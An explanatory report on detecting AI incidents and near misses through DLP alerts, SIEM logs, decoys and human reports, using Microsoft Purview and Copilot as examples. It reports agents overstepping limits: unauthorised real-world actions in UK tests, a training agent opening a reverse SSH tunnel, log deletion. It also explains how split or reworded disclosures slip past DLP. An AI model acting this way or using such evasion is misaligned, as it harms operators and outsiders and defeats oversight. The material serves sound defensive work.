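# Detecting AI incidents and near misses: alerts, logs and human reports

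## What counts as an AI incident or near miss, and how one comes to light

AI incident detection means finding out that an AI system in use has done harm or gone beyond the limits its operators set. It borrows most of its methods from computer security, where programs keep logs, software raises alerts on suspicious entries and people decide which alerts point to a real problem. Those methods work best when a failure shows up as an error or an intruder, but an AI system can fail without either. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports on a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held in May 2026. A concern raised there was that a technically secure system can still do harm through a wrong output, an unsafe decision or an unintended action.

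Suppose a company asks an agent (an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools) to compare suppliers' prices for office furniture. The agent's account on the purchasing system can place orders as well as read offers. The agent orders four hundred chairs that nobody asked for. The login is valid, the ordering tool accepts the request, and every program involved reports success. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, uses a similar purchasing agent to argue that permission to use a tool does not authorise every use of it.

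The example of the chairs is invented, but real agents have overstepped in a similar way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had disabled some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do, so these results don't show how often products on sale would take such actions.

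### Whether harm must have occurred

Whether either event is an "AI incident" depends on the definition used. Many later texts start from the definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets these out after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident requires actual harm. It is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Health includes psychological harm, and damage to property includes an organisation's financial loss, so the event with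 the chairs is an incident once the company has lost money on them.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Perset and Aranda include in this category both near misses (events that could have led to an incident) and risks in a system's design, training or operating context. The purchasing account with too many permissions is a hazard from the day someone creates it, but there is no near miss until something happens.

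US agencies have since defined incidents differently. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains, an executive order directs federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to fix the scope of a task or keep human oversight. The rules may be implicit, so the operator need not have written them down. A control near-miss is an event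 that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The US agencies' definition doesn't mention harm, so under it a near miss is an event that almost broke a limit, whereas for the OECD it is an event that almost did harm. The British test runs are hazards in the OECD's sense because no harm was found. The agents' dealings with real people and projects also look like a control incident, provided one judges them significant.

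The word "uninstructed" also narrows the American definition. It excludes whatever an operator or "any adversarial source" directed the agent to do. If the agent ordered the chairs because someone had hidden an instruction to do so in a supplier's web page, which is called prompt injection, the order is not a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of a security vendor, calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for an investigator who wants to know whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. It also follows an older division between security and safety reporting. As *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes it, security reporting treats the system's operator as the victim of an attacker who exploits a weakness, so the report needs facts about the attacker, while safety reporting concerns harm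 that the AI system does to others. NIST is considering the same split for its general incident-response guide, with one part on cybersecurity and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. But the split comes too early for detection, because whoever first notices the order sees the same log entry whether or not an attacker caused it, and learns the cause only afterwards.

Laws and public databases also define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares them and finds that policy texts mostly require realised harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" does, and these incidents must be reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Under California's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" mostly means death, injury or catastrophic harm. However, even without such harm, the term also covers a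 frontier model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. The British agents probably would not qualify even under the deception clause, since on the published facts they deceived an outside maintainer and not their developer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses a broader definition that includes an alleged harm or "near harm".

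These choices change the totals. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, which works from clusters of news articles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combined records from both and from a third collection. From the OECD records that no curated entry covered, it kept only those in which harm had occurred. It counted each harmful event or continuous episode once, including any later lawsuits and recalls. In doubtful cases it kept records separate, because wrongly merging two incidents removes one from the count. Sidhu and colleagues regard how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem. If the agent orders chairs on three afternoons because of the same fault, that might be one incident or three.

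A workable definition of an AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use contributes to actual harm or to a real breach of the limits set for the system. Harm alone is a poor threshold because people monitoring a running system often have to act before they know what harm an action has done. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident if a safeguard, a person or luck had not stopped it. By these definitions, the British runs were incidents because the agents did act on outsiders. If a firewall had blocked the first request to the outside project, that run would have been a near miss.

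### From event to confirmed incident

An event comes to light in steps. First, something must record it or someone must notice it. Any record or report that may show an incident or near miss is a signal. A signal becomes an alert when a rule or a model picks it out for someone's attention. A person, or software under a person's control, then triages the alerts, a first sorting by urgency into false alarms, near misses and incidents. An investigation then confirms or rejects that first judgement. The chairs could be missed at any of these steps.

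The purchasing system will have recorded the order, but there may be no record of how the agent came to place it. That information belongs in a tool-action log, which records an agent's tool calls (requests to programs outside the model, such as a database query or a payment) with their arguments, permissions and results. Many organisations have security monitoring that predates agents. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changed model behaviour and unauthorised agent actions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also considers existing detective controls inadequate where nobody can observe the reasons for a system's decision.

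Even when records exist, different companies may hold them. TechRadar points out that if a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the sequence of the agent's steps, while the customer has the audit logs of the systems it acted on. Neither may be able to reconstruct the event alone. An agent could also alter the records, which is why the October practices call for operators to keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs.

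Most recorded events are harmless, so an incident can still be missed if no rule singles out the event that matters. An order from a valid account through an approved tool matches no rule unless someone has stated that this agent should not place orders. The October practices therefore begin detection by defining each agent's intended boundary and scope of action. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys that operators place where an agent has no business, so that any contact with one is suspicious. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes them as a way to catch agents that have gained access outside their bounds. AI providers monitor in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and more thorough ones that examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs.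 An exchange that the first screen does not flag may not be examined again until the periodic review.

Triage is difficult because of the volume of alerts, each of which needs a person's judgement. Sidhu and colleagues expect it to become harder to balance sensitivity against workload as systems grow. An analyst with a long queue could easily dismiss the alert about the chairs after checking the account, the tool and the transaction and finding them all in order. A severity scale might help, but providers and sectors have no common one for AI, so companies can rank the same event very differently, from trivial to urgent.

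Investigators may lack the evidence to confirm an incident. An AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so rerunning the task may not reproduce the failure, and investigators then depend on the records the organisation kept. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, however fluent, and Eurasia Review recommends checking it against tool logs, network records and the accounts of the people affected. The October practices add that humans should verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family should cross-check them. Even confirmed events can be missing from the statistics if companies classify them differently, for example if one files an event as a safety anomaly and another files a similar event as a research artefact.

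People can bring an incident to light without a log or a rule, as when a warehouse manager phones to ask about four hundred chairs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yan and others of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services. The study found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It counted service incidents, so the figure does not apply directly to AI incidents as defined here, but it suggests that automated monitoring has large gaps even where engineers are watching for faults.

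### Measures of a detector

Recall is the share of real incidents that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged events that are real incidents. The last two are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms, but they are shares of different totals. When incidents are rare, a detector can flag a tiny fraction of harmless events and still produce mostly false alarms.

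Recall is the hardest of these to know in practice. Calculating it requires knowing how many incidents the detector missed, and nobody has a complete count except in a test with planted failures. Recall also depends on how an incident is defined. A detector that catches every harmful event and half of the harmless breaches has perfect recall under the OECD's definition, but lower recall if harmless breaches also count as incidents.

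Detection delay is the time from the first unsafe action until the responsible people recognise it, so an unread alert does not end the delay. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and that the tip went undetected for 72 days. Detection delay does not include the time an organisation then takes to tell those affected. The same article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the time passed before OpenAI knew about the breach.

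### Where different failures show

The chairs would appear in only some records, and other failures would leave different patterns. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive data leaving approved places and warns about it or blocks it. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from many sources and raises alerts on patterns across them. An application log is the AI product's own record of requests, responses and errors. The human sources include users, staff, outsiders and reviewers, who check an AI system's output or proposed action before or after it takes effect. The entries below are judgements based on what each source can record, not measured rates.

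| Failure | DLP | SIEM | Application log | Tool-action log | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Main: recognisable data on a watched channel | Partial: unusual volume or destination | Partial: if it keeps prompts and outputs | Main: if the data left through a tool | Partial: a recipient or the data's owner |
| Action outside the task | Rare | Partial: if it departs from the account's usual pattern | Rare | Main | Main: whoever bears the effect |
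| Manipulation by hostile text | Rare: only a resulting leak | Partial: later effects | Main: if it keeps the text the model read | Main: actions that change after the reading | Rare |
| Wrong or harmful output | Rare | Rare | Partial: holds the output, seldom a sign that it is wrong | Rare: unless the output sets off an action | Main |
| Gradual change in behaviour | Rare | Partial: against a baseline | Main: by comparison over weeks | Main: a shifting mix of tools and targets | Partial: regular users |

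Software is least helpful for detecting wrong output. A false medical answer and a correct one look alike in an application log, and it usually takes a reader who knows the subject to tell them apart. Software matters more for detecting hostile text, because the person whose agent reads a poisoned web page may never see the page. The table doesn't list the SIEM as the main source for any failure because the SIEM works on records that other systems send it. If it never receives the tool-action log, it can reveal an action outside the task only through side effects, such as an account that is active at an odd hour.

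### Why near misses matter for detection

Other industries treat near misses as useful information. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules, which require investigation of near misses without blame, and the Basel II banking framework, which uses near-miss data in managing operational risk. People often explain such practices with an accident triangle, which has many unsafe acts and near misses at the base and a few serious accidents at the top. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World* calls the events at the base leading indicators, because they increase before serious harm does, and recommends the same approach for cybersecurity.

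There is little direct evidence that AI near misses outnumber harms. Ten of the British runs broke limits and none led to known harm, which supports the claim, but they are one set of tests under unusual conditions. The OECD monitor, by contrast, lists fewer hazards than incidents, probably because it relies on newspapers, which report a harm far more readily than a payment that a bank refused. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance for AI, so nobody can measure the ratio properly.

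A stronger reason to collect near misses is that they can have the same causes as incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into system factors, contextual factors such as the tools available to it, and cognitive errors, which are the most immediate cause but arise from the other two. The framework applies to hazards as well as incidents. Suppose that, a month before the chairs arrived, the same agent had tried to order a thousand desks and a spending limit had rejected the order. The excessive permission and the misread task would have been the same, and the rejected tool call would have revealed both before any money was spent. Organisations can learn from such cases only if they keep records of failed actions, and the October practices ask operators to preserve rejected actions and tool calls where an investigation needs them. Staff can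 also replay these records to test whether a new rule would have raised an alert.

Near-miss counts, however, can rise either because an agent has become less reliable or only because someone switched on better logging. They also over-represent failures for which a safeguard already existed, since a block leaves a log entry. When a person prevents the harm, there is a record only if that person reports it, which is a practical reason for aviation's no-blame rule. When luck prevents it, for instance because the supplier had run out of chairs, the log may show only an unfulfilled order.

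## Data-loss-prevention alerts on AI tools

Data-loss-prevention (DLP) software checks content when, for example, someone sends an email, copies a file to a USB stick or pastes text into a website. If the content matches a rule, the software can log the event and alert an administrator, as well as warn the user or block the action. Companies used DLP long before chatbots existed, and vendors have since extended it to AI tools. Purview, Microsoft's data protection and compliance product, is a convenient example because its public documentation explains the matching in detail and because it covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs.

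### How DLP recognises sensitive text

The simplest rules match text against a pattern. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types* explains that a pattern has a primary element, such as a run of nine digits, and may have supporting elements, such as the words "social security number". A supporting element counts only if all of it lies close enough to the primary one, within 250 characters in Microsoft's examples, so a customer's surname that starts inside that distance and ends outside it doesn't count.

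Some numbers also contain a built-in check. Microsoft's *Credit card number* defines a card number as 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn test. The test doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The short number 5488 passes, because 8 + 7 + 4 + 1 = 20, but 5487 gives 19 and fails. About one in ten arbitrary strings of digits passes by chance, so the test removes most order numbers and tracking codes but not all. Argentina's national identity number has no checksum, so Purview's rule for it requires a keyword such as "DNI" nearby.

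Each match gets a confidence level (low, medium or high) based on how much supporting evidence surrounds it. Alerting only on high-confidence matches produces the fewest false alarms but the most misses. Microsoft suggests that administrators pair high confidence with a low count, such as five to ten matches, and low confidence with a higher count, such as 20 or more. Those settings are better suited to detecting a leaked customer list than a single customer's card number.

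Microsoft also claims that low and medium confidence levels leave few or no sensitive items undetected, but this can only be true of text that still contains the pattern. Neither that page nor Microsoft's description of DLP for Copilot gives a measured recall or false-positive rate for prompts. A company would have to measure these rates itself by planting test records in prompts.

Exact matching reduces false alarms by comparing text with a list of real values. A company supplies a table of, for example, its customers' card numbers, names and dates of birth. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the table can hold up to 100 million rows and the company can refresh it daily. Before uploading the table, the company turns each value into a hash, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. The software first searches a text for a pattern,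 such as the format of a card number. It then hashes any match, looks for that hash in the table, and checks whether other details of the same person are nearby. A random number that passes the Luhn test rarely belongs to a customer, so few false alarms remain. However, because the pattern search comes first, the primary value must have a recognisable format, which rules out free text such as a customer's written complaint.

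DLP software can use a fingerprint to detect documents that follow a template, such as a patent application or a patient form. It derives word patterns from the blank template and looks for documents that share them. According to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, the template must have at least 256 characters, because a shorter one has too few word patterns for reliable matches. Administrators also choose how close a match must be. In an example from Microsoft, a match of 50% counts as low confidence, 70% as medium and 90% as high. Microsoft advises raising the minimum if there are many false alarms and lowering it if there are many misses. Microsoft's fingerprints don't work on password-protected files, files that contain only images, or files larger than 4 MB.

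Trained classifiers are machine-learning models that learn from examples to recognise a type of document, such as a contract or a medical note. Microsoft lists them alongside patterns as a way to find sensitive data in the prompts and responses of AI apps. A classifier may recognise a medical note even after someone has changed every sentence in it. But its results are harder to check, because there may be no matched number for an investigator to look at.

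Unlike all of these methods, a rule based on sensitivity labels checks a file's tag, such as "Confidential", and ignores its content. It can therefore protect a strategy paper that contains no recognisable number. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that files nobody has labelled are not protected. Software can apply labels automatically, but *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), from the blog Information security and compliance, gives a limit of 500,000 files per organisation per day. At that rate, labelling an archive of 20 million files would take 40 days.

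### Where DLP can inspect AI use

On a company computer, DLP can check text as the user pastes it into a website. Microsoft says Purview can warn or block users on Windows computers who try to share sensitive information with an outside AI site through a browser. Administrators can let users override the warning. The check happens before the data reaches the AI provider, but it requires the company's software on the device, so it can't check what an employee types on a personal phone.

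A network proxy, a server through which a company routes its internet traffic, can cover programs other than the browser. It has to decrypt traffic to read prompts, and it can't inspect connections that bypass it or programs that block decryption. Microsoft says Purview has a ready-made policy for detecting sensitive information that users share with AI over the network. *Information security and compliance* also mentions network DLP for all websites, and advises companies to agree their position on privacy with works councils early. This is sensible because a check that reads all web traffic also reads employees' private browsing.

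Neither of these checks helps much with an assistant inside the office suite, which can read a company file without sending anything through the user's browser. Copilot therefore has its own checks. Microsoft describes one for the text that users type and another for the files and emails that Copilot draws on. If a typed prompt contains a card number, a rule can stop Copilot from answering, or only stop it from using the prompt in an outside web search. Another rule can exclude stored files and emails that have a certain label. Copilot then doesn't use their content, though it may still list them as sources.

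These checks don't cover calendar invitations, emails sent before 2025, or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive, Microsoft's two cloud file stores. They also can't scan files uploaded with a prompt, a gap that *Information security and compliance* still listed in November 2026. An employee can therefore get an answer after uploading a spreadsheet of ten thousand card numbers, even though typing a single number may bring a refusal. Microsoft plans to close another gap with a control due in January 2027, which would keep sensitive but unlabelled items out of answers from Cowork, its agent for office tasks, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

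Administrators also have to check whether a rule is being enforced. According to Microsoft, its default policy for sensitive data in Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, which only logs events. A company might see the policy in its list and assume that it blocks such prompts.

Companies that build their own AI applications can put a gateway, a program that inspects and forwards requests, in front of the model or its tools. A gateway in front of the model can read the response and the whole prompt, including passages the application added from company files. A gateway in front of the tools can read what an agent is about to send, such as the text of an email, which a tool-action log should also record. A passage may reach the gateway without the label of the file it came from, in which case the gateway can check only the wording. The gateway can't inspect anything the application sends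 by another route.

The largest blind spot is AI tools that the company has not approved. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* cites a report by the security vendor Netskope that almost a third of workers use AI covertly at work. Netskope sells protection against this problem, so the figure is weak evidence of how common it is. DLP can miss such use because Microsoft identifies outside AI apps from browser activity and a catalogue of known services. A new service may not yet be in the catalogue, and a program on an employee's own laptop doesn't use a company browser. Microsoft has also widened its discovery of agents that run on users' computers from 3 types to 60, according to *Information security and compliance*. Before that change, a company that relied on the feature could have missed dozens of other agent types in use. A department with no DLP alerts may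 therefore still have staff who use unapproved AI, for example on their phones.

### The same customer record in three disclosures

Suppose a company keeps a file on a customer named Maria Keller. It lists her date of birth (14 March 1971), her payment card number and her debt of €8,200, with a note that she fell behind on payments after an operation. An employee pastes the whole file into a public chatbot on a company laptop to draft a reminder letter. A second employee asks the company's own assistant why Ms Keller hasn't paid. The assistant finds the file and summarises it: "A customer in her mid-fifties owes us about eight thousand euros and has been struggling since her surgery."

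The table shows what each check would probably do if the company had set it up at the usual inspection points.

| Check | Record pasted into a chatbot | Record fetched by the assistant | Summary written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern and checksum | Match on the card number | No match: the question contains no number | No match |
| Exact match | Match on the card number and name | No match on the question | No match |
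| Fingerprint | Match only if the paste includes enough of the form's wording | No match on the question | No match |
| Trained classifier | Possible match | Unlikely match on the question | Possible match on health or debt |
| Sensitivity label | No match: the pasted text has lost the file's label | Match if the file has a label that the rule covers | Match only if the summary is in a file with an inherited label |

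DLP most easily catches records that users paste into an AI tool, which is what companies originally bought it to do. When the tool fetches a record itself, detection depends almost entirely on the record's label. Microsoft's *Configure DLP Policies for M365 Copilot and Agent 365 Locations* warns that without suitable policies, Copilot and agents process every document the user can access. Users can often access more than anyone intended. Bertram describes an analyst who can open a library of confidential board papers because someone gave a project group access three years earlier. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, he receives a summary of papers he might never have found on his own. Every access check has worked correctly, so there is no error to record.

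Matching fails on the summary because patterns, hashes and fingerprints compare characters or words, and the model has replaced them. "Mid-fifties" doesn't fit a date pattern, and the name is gone. Even a slightly altered card number would produce a different hash. The summary also shares almost no wording with the form, so lowering the fingerprint threshold from 90% to 50% wouldn't help. But a colleague who knows the customers could still identify Ms Keller. People could always paraphrase a document to get around DLP, but it took effort and usually intent. An assistant paraphrases as a normal part of its work, so a sensitive record can lose every feature that DLP can recognise without anyone trying to hide it.

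Labels can survive rewording if the software passes them on. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) asked Copilot to turn a highly confidential conversation about an invented company takeover into a Word report. The report received the "Highly Confidential" label although he never opened the label menu. Since a release of 1 July 2026, files that Copilot generates take the highest label in the data it used. Kusenberg stresses that the label comes from the sources and that Copilot does not reassess the content. According to Microsoft, Cowork also displays the highest-priority label of the data behind a chat. Inherited labels are a better defence against paraphrase than any form of text matching, but they only work if someone labelled the original record. They also fail if the employee copies the two lines about Ms Keller into a plain chat message.

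Spreading a disclosure over several requests causes a similar problem. If one request contains Ms Keller's name, another her date of birth and a third her card number, a rule that needs these details within 250 characters of each other will not match, unless the software joins the requests before it checks them. Even the basic pattern misses a 16-digit card number split in half, because neither half has 14 digits. Count thresholds have the same weakness. If a rule raises an alert at ten card numbers and an agent sends nine in each of twelve requests, 108 numbers leave the company without an alert.

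An agent that works through a customer table row by row will send one record at a time, so it can stay below an alert threshold without anyone planning it. A product could add up the matches for each user or agent over a day, or check a whole session as one text. The company would then have to store more sensitive text for longer, and unrelated fragments would sometimes combine into a false match. A reworded disclosure would still get through because it produces no matches to add up.

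### What an alert contains and what it can mean

A DLP alert typically identifies the user, the time, the app or device, the rule that matched, the type of data and the number of matches. It also shows whether the software logged the activity, warned the user or blocked the activity. According to Microsoft, its audit log can add how and when a user interacted with an AI app, the Microsoft 365 service involved, and references to the company files that the app accessed, with their labels.

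The investigator still has to find out whether the match is real, whether the data reached the AI provider, and what happened to the answer. A 16-digit number that passes the Luhn test could be an order number. If the user overrode a warning, the alert shows that the user tried to continue, but the page may have failed to load. The investigator may also need someone else's help to read the prompt. Microsoft offers a role that lets an administrator edit the DLP policies for Copilot but not read prompts and responses. This protects employees' privacy, but the person who maintains a rule may be unable to tell whether its alerts are correct. Purview keeps prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where an investigator with search rights can retrieve them.

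Even a correct match can have different causes. In the simplest case, an employee has made a mistake, such as pasting Ms Keller's record into a chatbot to save time. The prompt will usually show this, because it contains both the record and an ordinary work request. If the software blocked the paste, the event is a near miss. If the employee overrode a warning and the record reached the provider against company policy, it is an incident, even if nobody misused the data. Giving the employee an approved tool for the same task would probably prevent more repeats than a reprimand.

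When an assistant has too much access, the user's question is harmless, but the audit log lists a file that the user had no reason to read. The remedy is to correct the permissions on the library, not to warn the user. The investigator should then look for other people who received answers from the same files, since the old permission applies to the whole project group. This kind of case may never trigger a DLP alert, because the data has stayed inside the company and the rule may cover only labelled files.

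An agent that sends data out is the most urgent of these cases, because it can repeat the action many times before anyone reads the alert. Hidden instructions in a web page may have prompted the transfer, or the agent may have misunderstood its task. If the agent works under an employee's account, the alert can look exactly like one caused by that employee's mistake. Information security and compliance recommends that companies treat agents as insiders and give each one its own managed identity with minimal access. The alert would then at least name the agent, but the investigator would still need the agent's trace to learn what prompted the transfer, and might need identity and network events to learn where the data went. Data may also leave without passing through a chatbot, for example over FTP or SFTP, two older methods for moving files in bulk. Purview now checks these transfers, but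 only on managed Windows devices.

### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails labelled "Confidential" even though companies had set DLP rules to keep them out of Copilot's answers. The rules failed without producing a visible error. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a notice of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

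A test in the article also showed how the rule should work. The writer sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had reached his organisation by then. The fault had affected the organisation too, but although he writes about this software for a living, he had not noticed until a reader commented on his website.

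Customer reports revealed the fault. Office365ITPros dates the first of them to 21 January, almost two weeks before Microsoft's notice. The Stack is more cautious about that date, because Microsoft later described the issue as ongoing since 21 January, which could mean the day the fault began or the day the first reports arrived. If the fault began that day, Microsoft took at most 13 days to recognise it. If the date refers to the first reports, the fault is older and nobody outside Microsoft can calculate the detection delay. Once it had logged the problem, Microsoft identified the code error and began to deploy a fix within three hours.

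The notice attracted little attention, which The Stack attributes to its bland wording. It mentioned Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages" but did not indicate that a data protection rule had failed, so an administrator who skimmed it could have taken it for a complaint about poor summaries. The news site BleepingComputer reported the story two weeks later.

Accounts of the harm differ. Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". The first claim is plausible, since users had written the emails themselves. The second is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own notice, which, according to TahawulTech, acknowledged that Copilot had summarised emails despite a label and a DLP policy. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for NHS staff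 in England, and the NHS told the BBC that the fault had exposed no patient information. However, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the fault led to privacy breaches. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether sensitive information had leaked within or outside companies. Even if nobody suffered harm, the fault was an AI incident in the sense of a real breach of limits, because Copilot processed emails that its operators had set it to exclude.

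The case shows a weakness of any control that produces a record only when it works. A label rule that blocks an email can leave an entry. If a code error makes Copilot skip the rule, the administrator sees the same empty list as in a week when nobody asked about confidential emails. More rules of the same type wouldn't have helped, because the error was in the software that was supposed to apply them.

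A company can reduce this risk by testing the control from outside. Office365ITPros points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder. Customers can run the same test by placing a harmless labelled email with an invented project name in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it. Bertram recommends recording Copilot's answer before the rule exists and comparing it with the answer afterwards, in case the test passes only because Copilot never found the item. Microsoft says a rule change can take up to four hours to take effect, so testers should wait before trusting the result. Searching the audit log for labelled files that Copilot accessed could also reveal a similar failure, but it might not have revealed this one, because Microsoft's description mentions files and not emails.

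## Security-operations alerts: what a SIEM sees when an AI system acts

DLP checks content, so it can miss a leaked customer record that a model has reworded. The activity around the leak may still stand out, for example if an account reads far more records than usual and then contacts a website for the first time. Security-operations teams look for such activity with a SIEM, which combines logs from many sources.

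### How logs become alerts

Suppose a company's billing agent reads customer records from a database and uploads them to an outside website. The database logs the agent's account and the number of records. The firewall may log only the network addresses of the agent's machine and the website. Neither entry alone shows that customer data left the company.

To join the two, the SIEM first translates them into common fields. SIEM guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a sender's address that appears as "src_ip" in one log and "sourceAddress" in another. The clocks also have to match. If the firewall's clock runs eleven minutes fast, a rule that looks for an upload within ten minutes of a database read will miss this upload.

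The SIEM then matches each log entry to an identity. One table shows which machine had the address in the firewall's log at that time, and another shows which agent was running on that machine. Cloud platforms can reassign an address to a different program within minutes, so an outdated table can point to the wrong agent.

Finally, the SIEM tests the combined records against rules, either on a schedule or when an analyst runs a search. The simplest rules match a single entry, such as a command that clears an audit log. A correlation rule matches several related entries, such as the database read and the upload.

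An empty alert list can be misleading. If only 10 of a company's 12 sign-in servers send logs to the SIEM, the SIEM can't raise alerts about the other two. The Australian guidance also warns that a failed query often returns no report, so staff may assume nothing happened. Companies therefore need to check that every source still sends logs, including the platform that runs their agents.

### Signals that can expose an AI system

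The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* recommends starting with records from individual computers, such as those of running programs and network connections, followed by records from firewalls and sign-in servers. Cloud, container and database logs are further down the list. The list has no separate category for AI agents, but most of an agent's actions pass through at least one of these systems. For each signal, the table gives a possible AI failure and an innocent event that could raise the same alert. Cloud API calls are requests that programs send to create, change or delete cloud resources.

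| Signal | AI failure it could show | Innocent cause of the same alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in or permission change | An agent that can't open a folder adds its account to a group that can | An administrator gives the agent a new job |
| Cloud API calls | An agent with orders to remove test data deletes a live database | A planned migration deletes the old copy |
| Process on a machine | A patching agent also deletes firewall logs | A scheduled job clears old logs to save space |
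| Outbound traffic | An agent opens a tunnel to an outside server | An engineer sets up remote maintenance |
| Service outage | Agents pass a task back and forth until the system overloads | A disk fails |
| Cost or volume spike | An agent repeats a failed step all night | Month-end billing triples the workload |
| Decoy credential | An agent tries a password that its task doesn't require | A security scanner tests every password it finds |

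*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an insider who asks a patching agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has broad write access, even though the insider has no authority over the logs. The computer's records would show that the agent's account deleted the logs, but perhaps not who asked it to. If the SIEM had already copied the logs, investigators could still read them.

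*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how, early one morning during the training of an agent model called ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations in outbound traffic from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The violations recurred on and off over several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training traces and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. In one episode, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that gives an outside computer access to it.

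Nobody had instructed the agent to do this, and the team's first sign of it came from the firewall, not the training curves. The firewall could flag the traffic without any information about AI because the agent had broken ordinary network rules. But the alerts pointed to servers, so the team needed the traces to connect the traffic to the agent. It would have had a much harder time if it had kept only the alerts or only the traces.

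Outages and cost spikes are less specific signals. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells software for controlling agents, says that a rogue agent is usually stuck in a loop that uses up tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. An attacker can also cause a cost spike deliberately, which Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, calls "Denial of Cash". Or a department may have started to use the agent more. The SIEM can show which account is responsible, but an analyst would need the tool-action log to see whether the agent is repeating one failed step or processing a thousand different invoices.

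### Decoys

Decoys, called canaries in the US agencies' October practices, should produce fewer false alarms than other signals. *PHANTOM* (2026) lists four classic kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. The SIEM needs only a simple rule to raise an alert on any contact with a decoy.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on agents that tried to steal records from a mock service. In a first exploratory run, the agent found a real key on a debugging page and ignored the decoys elsewhere. Ghifiardi then replaced that key with a decoy. The agent used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions, and doing so identified the agent and cut off its access. In the other session, it read the page but tried a different, invalid credential.

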